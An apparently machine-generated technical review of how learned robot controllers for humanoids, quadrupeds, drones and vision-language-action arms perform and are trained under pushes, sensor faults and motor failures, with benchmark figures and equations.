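# Safety of learned robot controllers under disturbances, sensor faults and actuator failures

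## Learned controllers and the conditions their tests leave out

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand, using equations of the robot's motion. A learned controller, or policy, instead uses a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters are set by training. Learned controllers now walk humanoids, fly drones and steer robot arms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes the capability these robots have demonstrated from their reliability in everyday use. Part of that reliability is safety under faults, which means that the robot avoids doing damage when someone pushes it, a sensor gives false readings or a motor fails. Developers mostly test on working hardware in ordinary surroundings, so even good results leave safety under faults largely unknown.

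### The control loop and how training fills it

A controller works in a loop, sensing the robot's state, choosing an action, and sensing again after the robot moves. *FlowStride* (2026) studies walking policies for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 45 numbers that give the turning rate of the pelvis, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the requested walking speed and heading change, the positions and speeds of twelve leg joints, and the policy's own last output. It uses the latest five sets of these numbers to compute twelve target angles, and a simple feedback rule at each joint pulls the joint towards its target a thousand times a second. The inputs leave out the body's forward speed because the real hardware cannot measure it directly. The physical 74 kg humanoid in *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation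 Tasks* (2026) works the same way, with the network running 100 times a second and the joint controllers 500 times.

In symbols, one turn of the loop is

$$o_t = h(x_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $h$ the sensors, $o_t$ their readings, $\pi$ the controller, $u_t$ its command, $d_t$ whatever acts on the robot from outside, and $f$ the physics, including the motors. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) gives a longer version for the G1 and concludes that the body's motion changes the network's next inputs, and the network's outputs change the next motion. This feedback loop causes much of the trouble with faults.

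Engineers obtain $\pi$ in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a score called the reward. The engineer defines the reward, for example by giving points for holding the requested speed and a penalty for falling. Engineers trained the 74 kg humanoid's walking policy in 4,096 parallel simulations on one graphics card, then used it on the robot without further training.

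Imitation learning trains a controller on recordings of an expert. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes its simplest form, behaviour cloning, as ordinary supervised learning, which fits a function from states to the expert's actions. The expert can be a person or another controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) surveys networks that copy a slow optimising controller because the copy runs faster. Imitation also supplies most of the training for vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. These motions often come in chunks of eight or so, which the arm carries out before the model processes another image.

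Reinforcement learning trains a controller to increase its average reward over simulated episodes, and behavior cloning trains it to reduce its average error over recorded states. States that never occur in training don't affect either average.

### Nominal conditions, disturbances and faults

Nominal conditions are the healthy hardware, accurate sensing and ordinary surroundings used in standard tests. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), the experimenters deliberately reproduce the usual situation by training walking policies on a fault-free body. They wait until after training to cut every motor to between 40 and 90% of its strength, make the body up to 60% heavier or change the floor's grip.

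A disturbance is an outside influence on the robot's motion, such as a push, a gust of wind or a slippery patch. It enters the loop through $d_t$. A sensor fault changes $h$ instead, so that the readings are wrong, late or missing. If the G1's gravity reading has a bias of five degrees, the policy corrects for a lean even when the robot is upright. If the readings arrive 100 milliseconds late, the policy responds to the body's state five control steps earlier. In a dropout, the joint readings stop. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) inject several such faults into a simulated arm, including loss of the joint and gripper readings and errors in the gripper's measured position.

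An actuator fault leaves the readings alone and changes what becomes of the command. *FT-WBC* (2026), on four-legged robots that carry an arm, gives exact definitions. A weakened motor delivers

$$\tau' = k\,\tau, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1,$$

where $\tau$ is the torque that a healthy motor would have delivered. At $k = 0.1$ a knee can barely help to hold the body up. At $k = 0$ it has no torque at all and in effect swings freely, folding as soon as weight comes onto it. For a locked joint, the simulation keeps the commanded angle within 0.05 radians, about three degrees, of a fixed value. A locked knee can still bear weight but cannot step, whereas a free-swinging knee moves easily and bears nothing, so a gait that copes with one may be useless for the other. Commands can also arrive late: the pilot design of *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of robot-arm models under changed hardware, included commands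 that the arm carried out 50 to 400 milliseconds behind time.

A fault's severity matters as much as its location and type. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) argues that methods that only locate the faulty joint ignore how much strength it still has. *CAPABLE* (2026) adds that there are too many combinations of joint, fault type and severity to cover in training. "Tolerates motor faults" is therefore nearly meaningless as a safety claim unless the test conditions are stated: which joints failed, the range of $k$, the type and strength of the pushes, and whether faults could occur mid-stride.

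### Why a good nominal score says little about faults

A 95% success rate is an average over test episodes, which include only the states that the controller reached with the robot in its tested condition. If a joint jams, the robot's dynamics $f$ change and the same controller visits different states. The original success rate puts no limit on what the network outputs in those states. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two vision-language-action models both succeeded in 95% of episodes without perturbations, but their success rates differed by almost eight percentage points when perturbations were added.

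Errors also compound in policies cloned from an expert. A small mistake takes the robot to a state that the expert seldom visited, where the policy is less accurate and the next mistake is larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error in execution that exceeds the achievable error on the expert's data by a factor of at least $e^{cH}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a positive constant. This holds even in systems where the effect of a single disturbance dies away by itself.

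The theorem describes the worst case, and its proof uses problems in which the demonstrations do not reveal which of two possible systems the learner faces. Policies that output chunks of actions can avoid this result, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Chunking has a drawback under faults, though, because a robot executing a chunk of eight commands does not respond to a push during those eight steps. For systems that are unstable without control, such as a standing humanoid, Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in error.

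The standard remedy is DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises. Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in the states it reached, add those examples to the data and retrain. Reinforcement learning already trains a policy on its own mistakes. But if the robot has no faults during training, the policy doesn't learn from the mistakes it would make after a fault.

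A learned policy can drift into unfamiliar states without any fault, and a fault makes this worse by adding an error at every step. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task. By then the arm was in an unfamiliar state, and releasing the joint did not return it to a familiar one. They also compared the states that follow from a locked joint with those that follow from random noise on the commands. The two groups look clearly different, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot rather than a measurement. If this difference holds up, testing with noisy commands is a poor substitute for testing with a locked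 joint.

### The failure set, and failing a task safely

A safety claim needs a definition of harm. The failure set is the set of states that the robot must never reach, and *Safety with Agency* (2025), which deals with racing cars, writes it as

$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : g(x) < 0\}.$$

The function $g$ is a margin. For the racing car it turns negative when the car leaves the track or touches another vehicle. For a humanoid it might be the height of the torso above some minimum.

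A robot can be outside $\mathcal{F}$ now and still be certain to fail later, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but it will in about 14 milliseconds, which is less than one control step of the walking policy above. Safety depends on velocity as well as position. In an example from *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot right beside a wall is safe as long as it is moving away. The safe region is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, and finding it requires a separate computation.

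Entering the failure set is also different from failing the task. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms "safety property" for a claim that some bad event never happens and "liveness property" for a claim that some good event eventually happens. A single recorded collision disproves the claim that a robot never collides, but no finite recording can disprove the claim that it eventually reaches its goal, because it might still do so later.

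Benchmarks mostly score whether the robot completes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety limits to existing simulated arm tasks, including 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transport and 5 millimetres of movement for an object that the robot should leave alone. Fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of episodes, even though the robot had no faults. The newer GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but was less safe. These rates measure how often policies break the limits better than they measure danger, because some limits are strict and a salt shaker that moves 6 millimetres counts the same as a heavy blow.

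Success rates in navigation tests can hide collisions. Pham (2026) points out in *Successful but Unsafe* that common tests let a simulated robot slide along whatever it hits. A guard against collisions did not change the success rate when sliding was allowed, but raised it by 7 to 29 percentage points when a collision stopped the robot.

After a fault, most operators aim for the robot to fail without causing harm. According to *CAPABLE*, the usual practice is to halt the robot, which is safe but costly. Halting is safe for an arm on a bench, but a drone cannot halt in the air and a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, so these robots must stay under control after a fault to be safe.

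### Three questions about a damaged robot

"Is it still safe?" can mean any of three things once a fault has occurred.

- Could any controller keep this robot out of the failure set from its present state, whatever the disturbances in the test envelope do?
- Does the controller in use keep it out, under every disturbance and fault in the envelope?
- How often does the controller in use let it in, if disturbances and faults occur with given probabilities?

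If the controller in use is safe under every condition in the envelope, then safety is possible there and the controller's failure rate within the envelope is zero. Neither inference works in reverse. One failure in a million trials shows that the controller is not always safe, though an operator might happily accept that rate. A controller that fails every time does not show whether a better one could stay safe.

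In *MAVEN* (2026), a policy trained only on a healthy drone completed 11% of its flights when one rotor was 45% weaker. Another policy, trained on a range of such losses, completed more than 96%. The experiment measured completed flights rather than safety, but it shows that the weaker rotor alone does not explain the first result. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) flew a drone through a forest after a rotor failure. Controllers for this situation typically give up control of the heading, let the drone spin, and use the remaining thrust to hold height and position. If the failure is detected too late, the ordinary controller may already have brought the drone to a state from which it cannot recover. Whether any controller could keep the drone safe therefore depends on its state at that moment, and this can change within a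 second.

When a fault makes a task impossible for a robot arm, harm is still avoidable because the arm can stay still. When Jo and colleagues locked the joint that does most of the vertical movement, success fell to zero with every method they tried, which they attributed largely to tasks that the arm could no longer physically perform. Extra friction in a joint left the tasks feasible, but success still dropped, so the controller was at fault.

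Unlike the other two questions, the frequency question requires a probability for each disturbance and fault. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as an expectation under a model of these probabilities, which comes from data or expert judgement. Revising the estimate of how often knees seize can therefore change a controller's estimated failure rate by a factor of ten, even if the controller stays the same.

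### Two meanings of "black box"

The information available determines which of these questions an analyst can answer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes between black boxes that are proprietary and those that are too complicated for any human to comprehend.

If the supplier does not disclose the network's internals, the analyst can still run it under chosen disturbances and record what happens. Random trials can estimate how often it fails, and a directed search may find a disturbance that makes it fail. Neither method can show that no such disturbance exists, because testing every disturbance could take infinitely many runs.

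An analyst who has the network's parameters can calculate how the output changes with each input and use that to guide the search. For a small network, verification software can also prove a bound on the output over a whole range of inputs. Neither method requires anyone to understand how the network works. Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such proofs when they wrote, so they counted them as black boxes whether or not anyone had access to the parameters. A small walking policy and a vision-language-action model may therefore allow very different claims, even if both are open to inspection.

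However, a proof about $\pi$ limits only the network's commands. A claim that the robot's motion is safe also needs a usable model of $f$, which an actuator fault alters, and the simulator may itself be a black box. Whether any controller could keep the robot safe does not depend on the network in use. That question can therefore be studied even if the supplier keeps the network secret, but it is hard to answer without a model of the damaged robot.

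## How controllers that pass nominal tests fare under disturbances and faults

The simplest way to test how faults affect a controller is to run it on the same tasks with and without them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with simulated robot arms, where a broken joint damages no hardware, and found that faults greatly reduce performance. Walking robots have done much better in several tests. Much of the contrast is probably due to differences in the conditions each controller was trained on.

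### Twenty-two ways to perturb an arm

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove or a mug in a microwave. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven public vision-language-action models on 40 of these tasks, applying one perturbation at a time. Ten of their 22 perturbations affect the camera images, four the written instruction, three the arm's readings of its own position, three the commands on their way to the motors, and two the objects on the table. They ran each perturbation at three severities on every task, with five random seeds. Including one unperturbed run per task and seed for comparison, that makes 13,400 runs per model and 93,800 in total. The perturbations appeared only in testing.

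The seven models completed 79 to 97% of their runs without perturbations, and 40 to 63% averaged over all the perturbations. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, ranked first in both conditions and UniVLA ranked last, but the order between them changed. CogACT rose from fifth to third, while AVA-VLA, which had been one point ahead of it without perturbations, fell almost nine points behind it. Scores on unperturbed runs are therefore some guide to performance under perturbation, but a gap of a point or two between good models is almost no help in predicting which will do better.

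The average also depends on which perturbations are included. Ten of the 22 are camera problems, so they weigh heavily in it, but other rows matter more to an operator with good lighting and a slow network. The table shows how much the rows differ for three of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of successful runs at the mild, medium and strong settings.

| Perturbation | π0.5 (97.0 clean) | OpenVLA-OFT (92.5 clean) | TBD-VLA (95.5 clean) |
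|---|---|---|---|
| Commands 1, 3 or 5 steps late | 72.5 / 63.5 / 35.0 | 59.0 / 44.0 / 14.5 | 65.0 / 55.0 / 42.5 |
| 5, 10 or 20% of commands dropped | 73.5 / 76.5 / 72.5 | 64.5 / 70.0 / 64.0 | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.0 |
| Arm's own readings missing | 69.5 / 72.5 / 70.5 | 61.0 / 33.5 / 6.5 | 68.0 / 39.5 / 0.5 |
| Motion blur in the images | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 |

All seven models performed worse with delayed commands than with dropped ones, keeping on average 48% of their clean success under delay and 70% under dropout. This is probably because a dropped command leaves the arm slightly short of where it should be, which the next camera image shows, whereas under a delay every command is based on out-of-date information. A delay of five steps and the loss of every fifth command can't be measured on a common scale, so the comparison holds only for these settings.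 At the mildest settings, the two faults reduced success about equally for the models in the table. The gap appeared at harsher settings because longer delays reduced success further, while dropping up to a fifth of the commands had little effect.

Some of the failures are cliffs. TBD-VLA succeeded in 68% of runs when a tenth of the arm's readings were missing and in almost none when all of them were. Blur did nothing further to it as the severity rose, but took π0.5 from 65% to 0.5%. A tester who had stopped at the mild setting would have passed both models on both faults. (The curve for missing readings mixes two changes, because the mild setting repeats the last good reading and the other two feed the model zeros.)

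I would not lean on the size of the overall drop, though, and neither should a safety case: the numbers contain an oddity.

High-quality JPEG compression barely changes an image, yet it lowered π0.5's success rate by more than 22 points. Under 16 of the 22 mildest settings, the model's success rate was between 69 and 76%, regardless of the type of perturbation. Adding more objects to the table even seemed to help, as success rose from 75.5% with one extra object to 93% with five. Part of the loss may therefore come from something the perturbed runs share other than the perturbations themselves. This problem affects comparisons between perturbed runs, such as delay against dropout or mild against strong, less than comparisons between clean and perturbed runs.

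### Lost inputs, wrong inputs and unused inputs

In the same tests, π0.5's success rate barely changed when the arm's own readings were missing, but dropped more when they were wrong. With random errors in the gripper's reported position and angle, the model succeeded 68.5% of the time at the mild setting and 31% at the strong one. The errors had a spread of 1 to 5 centimetres and 5 to 15 degrees.

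A model can also keep succeeding after it loses an input because it never used that input. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction reduced success fairly little, so they tried removing it. On one group of tasks, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT stayed about the same. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The model had appeared to tolerate rewording because it ignored the instruction. Success under a sensor fault is ambiguous in the same way, since the controller may be able to handle the fault or may never have used the sensor. Only a test in which the right action depends on that sensor can distinguish the two.

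Their camera tests come closer to a hardware fault. With the external camera blacked out, three models that also have a wrist camera still completed 43 to 67% of their runs. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. The wrist camera makes little difference in nominal tests, where OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with it and 95.3% without it. After the external camera's viewpoint was changed, the model scored 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it.

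### One locked joint

In June 2026 Jo and colleagues tested faults in the arm itself, rather than perturbations of commands and images. They ran 2,000 episodes for each fault on a simulated Franka Panda, which has seven joints. With one joint locked for the whole episode, the average success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6% to 48.4%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95.8% to 42.3%. These averages assume that every joint is equally likely to lock, but success ranged from 0 to 87% depending on the joint. The table gives the success rate of π0.5 in per cent, with joints numbered from the base.

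| Joint | Locked | Limited to 5% of its range | Friction × 150 | Friction × 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 81.6 | 46.6 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 67.7 |

Jo and colleagues trace the differences between joints to two quantities, which they multiply:

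$$S(j) = \bar{u}_j\,\bar{\kappa}_j.$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the share of its range that joint $j$ uses in successful fault-free runs, and $\bar{\kappa}_j$ is how far the gripper moves for a small turn of that joint. An engineer can compute both before any fault occurs and get at least a first guess at which joints' failure is most concerning.

The friction columns help to separate the damaged robot's physical limits from the controller's failures, because friction, unlike a lock, leaves every position within reach. π0.5 never succeeded with joint 1 locked, but it succeeded in 64% of runs with 150 times the normal friction in that joint, so the robot could still physically do most of the tasks with that much friction.

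That argument is weaker for joint 3. Jo and colleagues did not raise the motors' maximum force, and at 300 times the normal friction, success was about the same as with the joint locked. If the motor cannot overcome the friction, the joint is effectively locked. Running a different controller on the same damaged robot is a cleaner test. When Jo and colleagues added a learned correction to π0.5's commands, success with joint 2 locked rose from 37.5% to 56.1%, so at least 18 points of that loss were avoidable.

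Knowing which joint had failed did not improve performance. The researchers gave this information to a standard geometric method that moves the healthy joints to bring the gripper as close as possible to the model's target position. Average success fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.8%. They attribute this to the method correcting each step in isolation while the arm gradually folds into configurations that the model was not trained on. A version of π0.5 that they had trained to withstand perturbed inputs and commands did no better, at 47.5%, which fits their view that a noisy command and a stuck joint are different problems.

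Drift of this kind also explains why releasing a stuck joint did not restore success. Fei and colleagues tested the effect of an unfamiliar pose alone by changing only the starting pose of a healthy arm. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. None of the ten models stayed much above 50%. An operator who clears a fault may therefore have to move the arm back to a familiar pose before the model resumes.

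### Pushes and falls

Pushing a walking robot tests safety more directly, because the robot either falls or stays up. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, simulated a 15 kg four-legged Unitree Go2 on flat ground and suddenly changed its velocity once per run. They used six directions and ten sizes from 0.5 to 5 m/s, with 100 runs of each policy for every combination. The largest change is equivalent to pushing this robot with a force of 375 newtons for a fifth of a second. They counted the robot as surviving if, for the next 5.5 seconds, its trunk hit nothing and did not tip beyond about 46 degrees sideways or 57 degrees forwards or backwards.

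When pushed, the learned controller survived 77.3% of the time on average, compared with 50.4% for a model-based controller, which plans the forces on the feet by optimisation. Without a push, every controller in the comparison completed every run, so a nominal test would not have shown this difference.

The best-performing controller is a hybrid of a neural network and a model-based controller. A hundred times a second, the network sets where the feet should land, how hard they should push and how fast the gait should run, and the model-based controller turns those outputs into joint torques. The survival rate of a purely learned policy, which sets joint angles directly, was 54.0%. Banuş and colleagues did not match that policy's training to their own controller's, and they warn against treating the figure as an upper limit for the approach. Foot placement was the most valuable thing the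 hybrid's network learned. When they retrained the network without control over it, survival fell by almost 11 percentage points.

The hybrid had trained on pushes of up to 3 m/s in the same six directions used in this test, and it survived every push of up to 2 m/s. For pushes to the left, survival dropped to one half only at 4.2 m/s, compared with 2.3 m/s for the model-based controller. The hybrid could therefore handle stronger pushes than it had trained on, but the directions and type of push were the same as in training. Banuş and colleagues did not test pushes that twist the body.

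Other engineers accept that the robot will fall and train it to get up. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to walk, run and stand up again on the Tiangong 3.0, a 1.70-metre humanoid. In training, simulated pushes changed the robot's speed by up to 5 m/s, enough to knock it over, and half of the runs started partway through a get-up motion. The reward depended partly on how closely the robot's movements resembled human motions adapted to its body. After training, in simulated tests with forces of 1,600 to 2,000 newtons, the robot got up and returned to its commanded speed in 97% of trials.

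One comparison by Fu and colleagues shows that including a condition in training may not be enough. A variant trained without the reward for human-like motion reached only 8%, and it never stood up when it started from the ground, even though it was still rewarded for raising its torso. But it followed the commanded walking speed more accurately than any other variant, so a developer choosing by that nominal score would have picked the only policy that could not get up. The researchers trained each variant only once, but a gap between 8% and 97% is unlikely to be luck.

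### Walking and climbing with less sensing

Most humanoids rely on an inertial sensor in the body to tell which way is down. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, trained a Unitree G1 to walk without one. Their policy can work out its lean from the legs, because the feedback rule at each joint behaves like a damped spring:

$$\tau \approx K_p\,(q^{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q.$$

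The torque $\tau$ depends on the gap between the commanded angle $q^{\text{des}}$ and the measured angle $q$, scaled by a fixed gain $K_p$, and on the joint's speed $\dot q$, scaled by a fixed gain $K_d$. A leg that carries more weight sags further from its commanded position, so a network that receives both the joint readings and its own last command can estimate the force the ground exerts on the leg.

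In simulation this policy failed in 9.6% of runs, about two and a half times the 3.9% for a policy with the sensor. At those rates, leaving the sensor out is a poor defence against its failure. Even if the policy with the sensor failed every time the sensor did, it would still fail less often overall unless the sensor failed in more than about 6% of runs.

The experiment also does not test a sensor failure. Bhatt and colleagues trained the policy without the sensor from the start, so it had learned to rely on its legs. A policy that has always had the sensor may never learn to do so, and might keep using the sensor's readings when they go wrong mid-stride. The result does show that the remaining sensors provide enough information to walk, so losing this one need not make balance impossible.

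Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, came closer to testing a fault. Their four-legged ANYmal-D uses depth cameras to build a map of the ground, and a small network estimates both the height of each map cell and the variance of that estimate. When a new estimate with variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$ meets a stored one with variance $\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2$, and is not much less certain, it replaces the old one with probability

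$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{1/\hat\sigma_t^2}{1/\hat\sigma_t^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}.$$

Here, repeated guesses about the height of a hidden patch of ground do not make the estimate certain. The usual method would average the guesses and lower the variance each time, so the estimate would become more certain the longer the robot faced the patch. The walking policy receives the uncertainty along with the height.

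Zhang and colleagues then degraded the camera data in simulation beyond anything in training. Removing depth points or replacing them with random ones, both of which training had included in milder form, did not reduce success and sometimes raised it slightly. The researchers suggest that a patchier map makes the robot more cautious. With the upper front camera off, the robot still managed most terrains but struggled on courses with high obstacles to climb, where it needed that camera's view.

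How the fault reaches the controller may explain part of the difference from the arm models. In this system, the controller receives missing measurements marked as uncertain. In Chen and colleagues' strong setting, the controller receives a zero for a dead joint sensor, which could also be a real measurement.

### Tests on real robots

Physical tests of these faults are few and small. Jo and colleagues locked joint 4 or joint 5 of a real WidowX arm running π0.5, and the unmodified model failed every attempt to pick up and place a bowl. In simulation, locking the same-numbered joints on an arm of a different design had reduced performance by only about ten points. They did not test the other joints on the real arm because locking them made the task nearly impossible or put the hardware at risk, though a safety assessor would most want data on those faults. Bhatt and colleagues ran their policy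 on a real G1, where it kept its balance and recovered from pushes, but they present these runs as demonstrations, not as an estimate of reliability.

Fu and colleagues kicked the physical Tiangong robot 68 times while it stood, walked or ran. It stayed up 21 times and fell and got up again 38 times, and automatic hardware protection stopped the other nine trials. They correctly report that the robot recovered in every trial in which the controller kept running. Counting the nine stops as failures lowers the recovery rate to 87%, and those stops may well include the hardest impacts. Nobody measured the force of the kicks, so the result does not show how hard a kick the robot can withstand.

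Getting up after a fall also doesn't show that the robot is safe. If the failure set includes falling, the robot entered it at least 38 times, however quickly it recovered. In the timed trials, it fell in about a second and got up in less than three seconds. When a 64.5 kg machine works next to people, the fall is the dangerous part.

The evidence on robot arms has a similar gap. Nearly all of it comes from simulation, and the tests measure task completion, apart from a few noise tests that count violations of safety limits. An arm that stops short of a bowl gets the same zero as one that sweeps the bowl onto the floor. Late commands cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 59% to 14.5%, but these figures don't show whether the additional failures were harmless or involved, for example, driving the gripper into the table.

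## Training controllers to cope with faults

Engineers prepare a policy for faults by adding simulated damage to its training. Their methods differ in what information the controller has about the fault. With domain randomisation, it has to cope without any. Other controllers infer the fault from the robot's recent movements, or receive an estimate of how much strength each joint has left. When retraining the controller is impractical, engineers can freeze it and add a second system that corrects its commands.

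### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulated robot and its surroundings during training. The engineer chooses which quantities to vary, such as motor strength, mass, friction and sensor noise, and sets a range for each. In each episode the simulator draws a set of values $\xi$ from those ranges, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward over all the draws:

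$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[R(\pi_\theta, \xi)\big].$$

Training requires a simulator that can reproduce the fault, but once deployed, the controller needs only its usual sensors. Because it never receives $\xi$, it learns commands that work tolerably across the whole range of $\xi$.

That compromise reduces performance. *MAVEN* trained a policy with a small drone's mass randomised between 250 and 500 grams. Flying a 260-gram drone on a course with one sharp turn, this policy took 2.63 seconds, while a policy trained only for that mass took 1.54 seconds.

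The same researchers measured how severe a fault a policy can handle after randomised training. They trained the policy on drones in which one rotor had lost a random 0 to 50% of its maximum thrust, then tested it in simulation on 100 random five-waypoint courses at each of several thrust losses. It finished more than 96% of the courses at losses of up to 45%, but only 31% at a loss of 60%. A policy trained only on the healthy drone finished 69% at a loss of 30% and none at 60%. The researchers did not test losses between 45 and 60%, so the randomised policy's performance may have dropped sharply at 50%, the limit of its training range, or somewhat below or above it.

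The drone can still fly with a rotor that has lost 60% of its thrust. At full power its four healthy rotors lift 3.5 times its weight, or 0.875 of the weight each. To hover without spinning, each rotor must lift a quarter of the weight, and a rotor with a 60% loss can still lift 0.35 of it. By this arithmetic, the drone has to spin to hover only when the loss exceeds about 71%. Fast turns need more thrust than hovering, but another policy finished more than 70 of the same 100 courses at a 60% loss. At least 39 of the randomised policy's failures were therefore avoidable.

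Randomisation can also fail to improve average performance. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the robot-arm model π0 with randomly chosen perturbations of its camera images, surroundings and instructions. The resulting model averaged 61.8% success across 17 kinds of perturbation, compared with 62.6% for the original. Success with dead pixels in the image rose from 20.8% to 54.5%, but success with deliberately confusing instructions fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. The researchers suspect the model overfitted to a few easy perturbations.

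### Inferring the fault from recent motion

A short history of commands and the movements that followed can reveal a weak motor, which a single reading seldom does. If a drone keeps rolling to the left when it should fly level, a rotor on that side is probably weak.

The more successful policy in *MAVEN* uses this information. As the drone flies, the software stores short records, each with a reading, the command, the reward and the next reading. A small network, the encoder, turns record $n$ into a guess with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$ for each of six numbers that describe how the drone currently behaves. It then combines the guesses by multiplying their probability distributions, which gives

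$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

The policy receives the six numbers along with the current reading. In training, the encoder learns to produce numbers that help predict the drone's next change of position and its reward, without anyone defining what each number means. Training covered 20 faults (five levels of loss, from 10 to 50%, on each of four rotors), with 4,096 simulated drones per fault, and took 53 minutes on one graphics card. In use, both networks stay fixed and only the six numbers change.

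This policy finished nearly every course at losses of up to 45%, and it flew faster than the randomised one. At 60%, it finished over 70% of them, while the randomised policy finished 31%. The researchers then fitted a real drone with smaller propellers that cut one rotor's thrust by about 30, 45 or 70%, and the drone completed two courses at each level.

Those six flights relied on a motion-capture system, in which fixed cameras measured the drone's position and attitude accurately, and the damage was in place before take-off. In training, the encoder used up to 256 stored records, or about two and a half seconds at 100 steps a second. If it stores as many in flight, then for a while after a sudden failure the formula would combine records from before and after the failure, and the small combined variance would make the result look certain. A test with a rotor that weakens mid-flight would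 show how much this matters.

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to handle sudden motor failures. Their robot, Kyon, is a 68 kg quadruped, and they argue that a robot this heavy cannot recover with the quick steps that smaller robots use. In each training episode, one randomly chosen motor weakened at a random moment, at first to a quarter of its strength. Whenever the policy coped well with a weakened joint, the simulator weakened that joint slightly more in the next episode, until the motor gave no torque.

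During training, a second network, the critic, evaluates the policy's actions. It receives information available only in the simulator, including which joint has failed, and compresses it into 32 numbers. The policy is trained to reproduce those numbers from its last three sets of body readings, with a penalty on the squared difference. The critic is discarded after training, so the robot in use needs no fault signal. The robot still needs the height of the ground around each foot, which the simulator supplied.

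Gravina and colleagues also varied how many sets of readings the policy received. Going from one set to two gave by far the largest improvement, and longer histories added little. A power loss can apparently be detected within about a fiftieth of a second, at least in simulation. The policy also sets its own stepping rate. After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, but after a hip failure it kept using the affected leg. Knee failures were generally the hardest to withstand.

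Gravina and colleagues cut the power to a rear knee of the real Kyon robot while it was walking, and it kept walking. They had no system for mapping the ground, so they set the terrain input to zero and tested only on a flat floor. The test shows that the method can work on a heavy robot, but not how often it fails. The policy handled stairs and 13-degree ramps with failed joints only in simulation.

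### Giving the controller an estimate of joint health

An engineer can also make the diagnosis explicit. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, each joint $j$ has a health value $h_j$ between 0 and 1, and the simulator multiplies each command by it:

$$u'_j = h_j\,u_j.$$

A separate network estimates all the health values from the last ten readings and commands. The simulator provides the true values, so training can correct the estimates directly. The policy receives the estimates as extra inputs and learns to shift effort away from weak joints. In use, the controller needs only its normal readings and a record of its commands.

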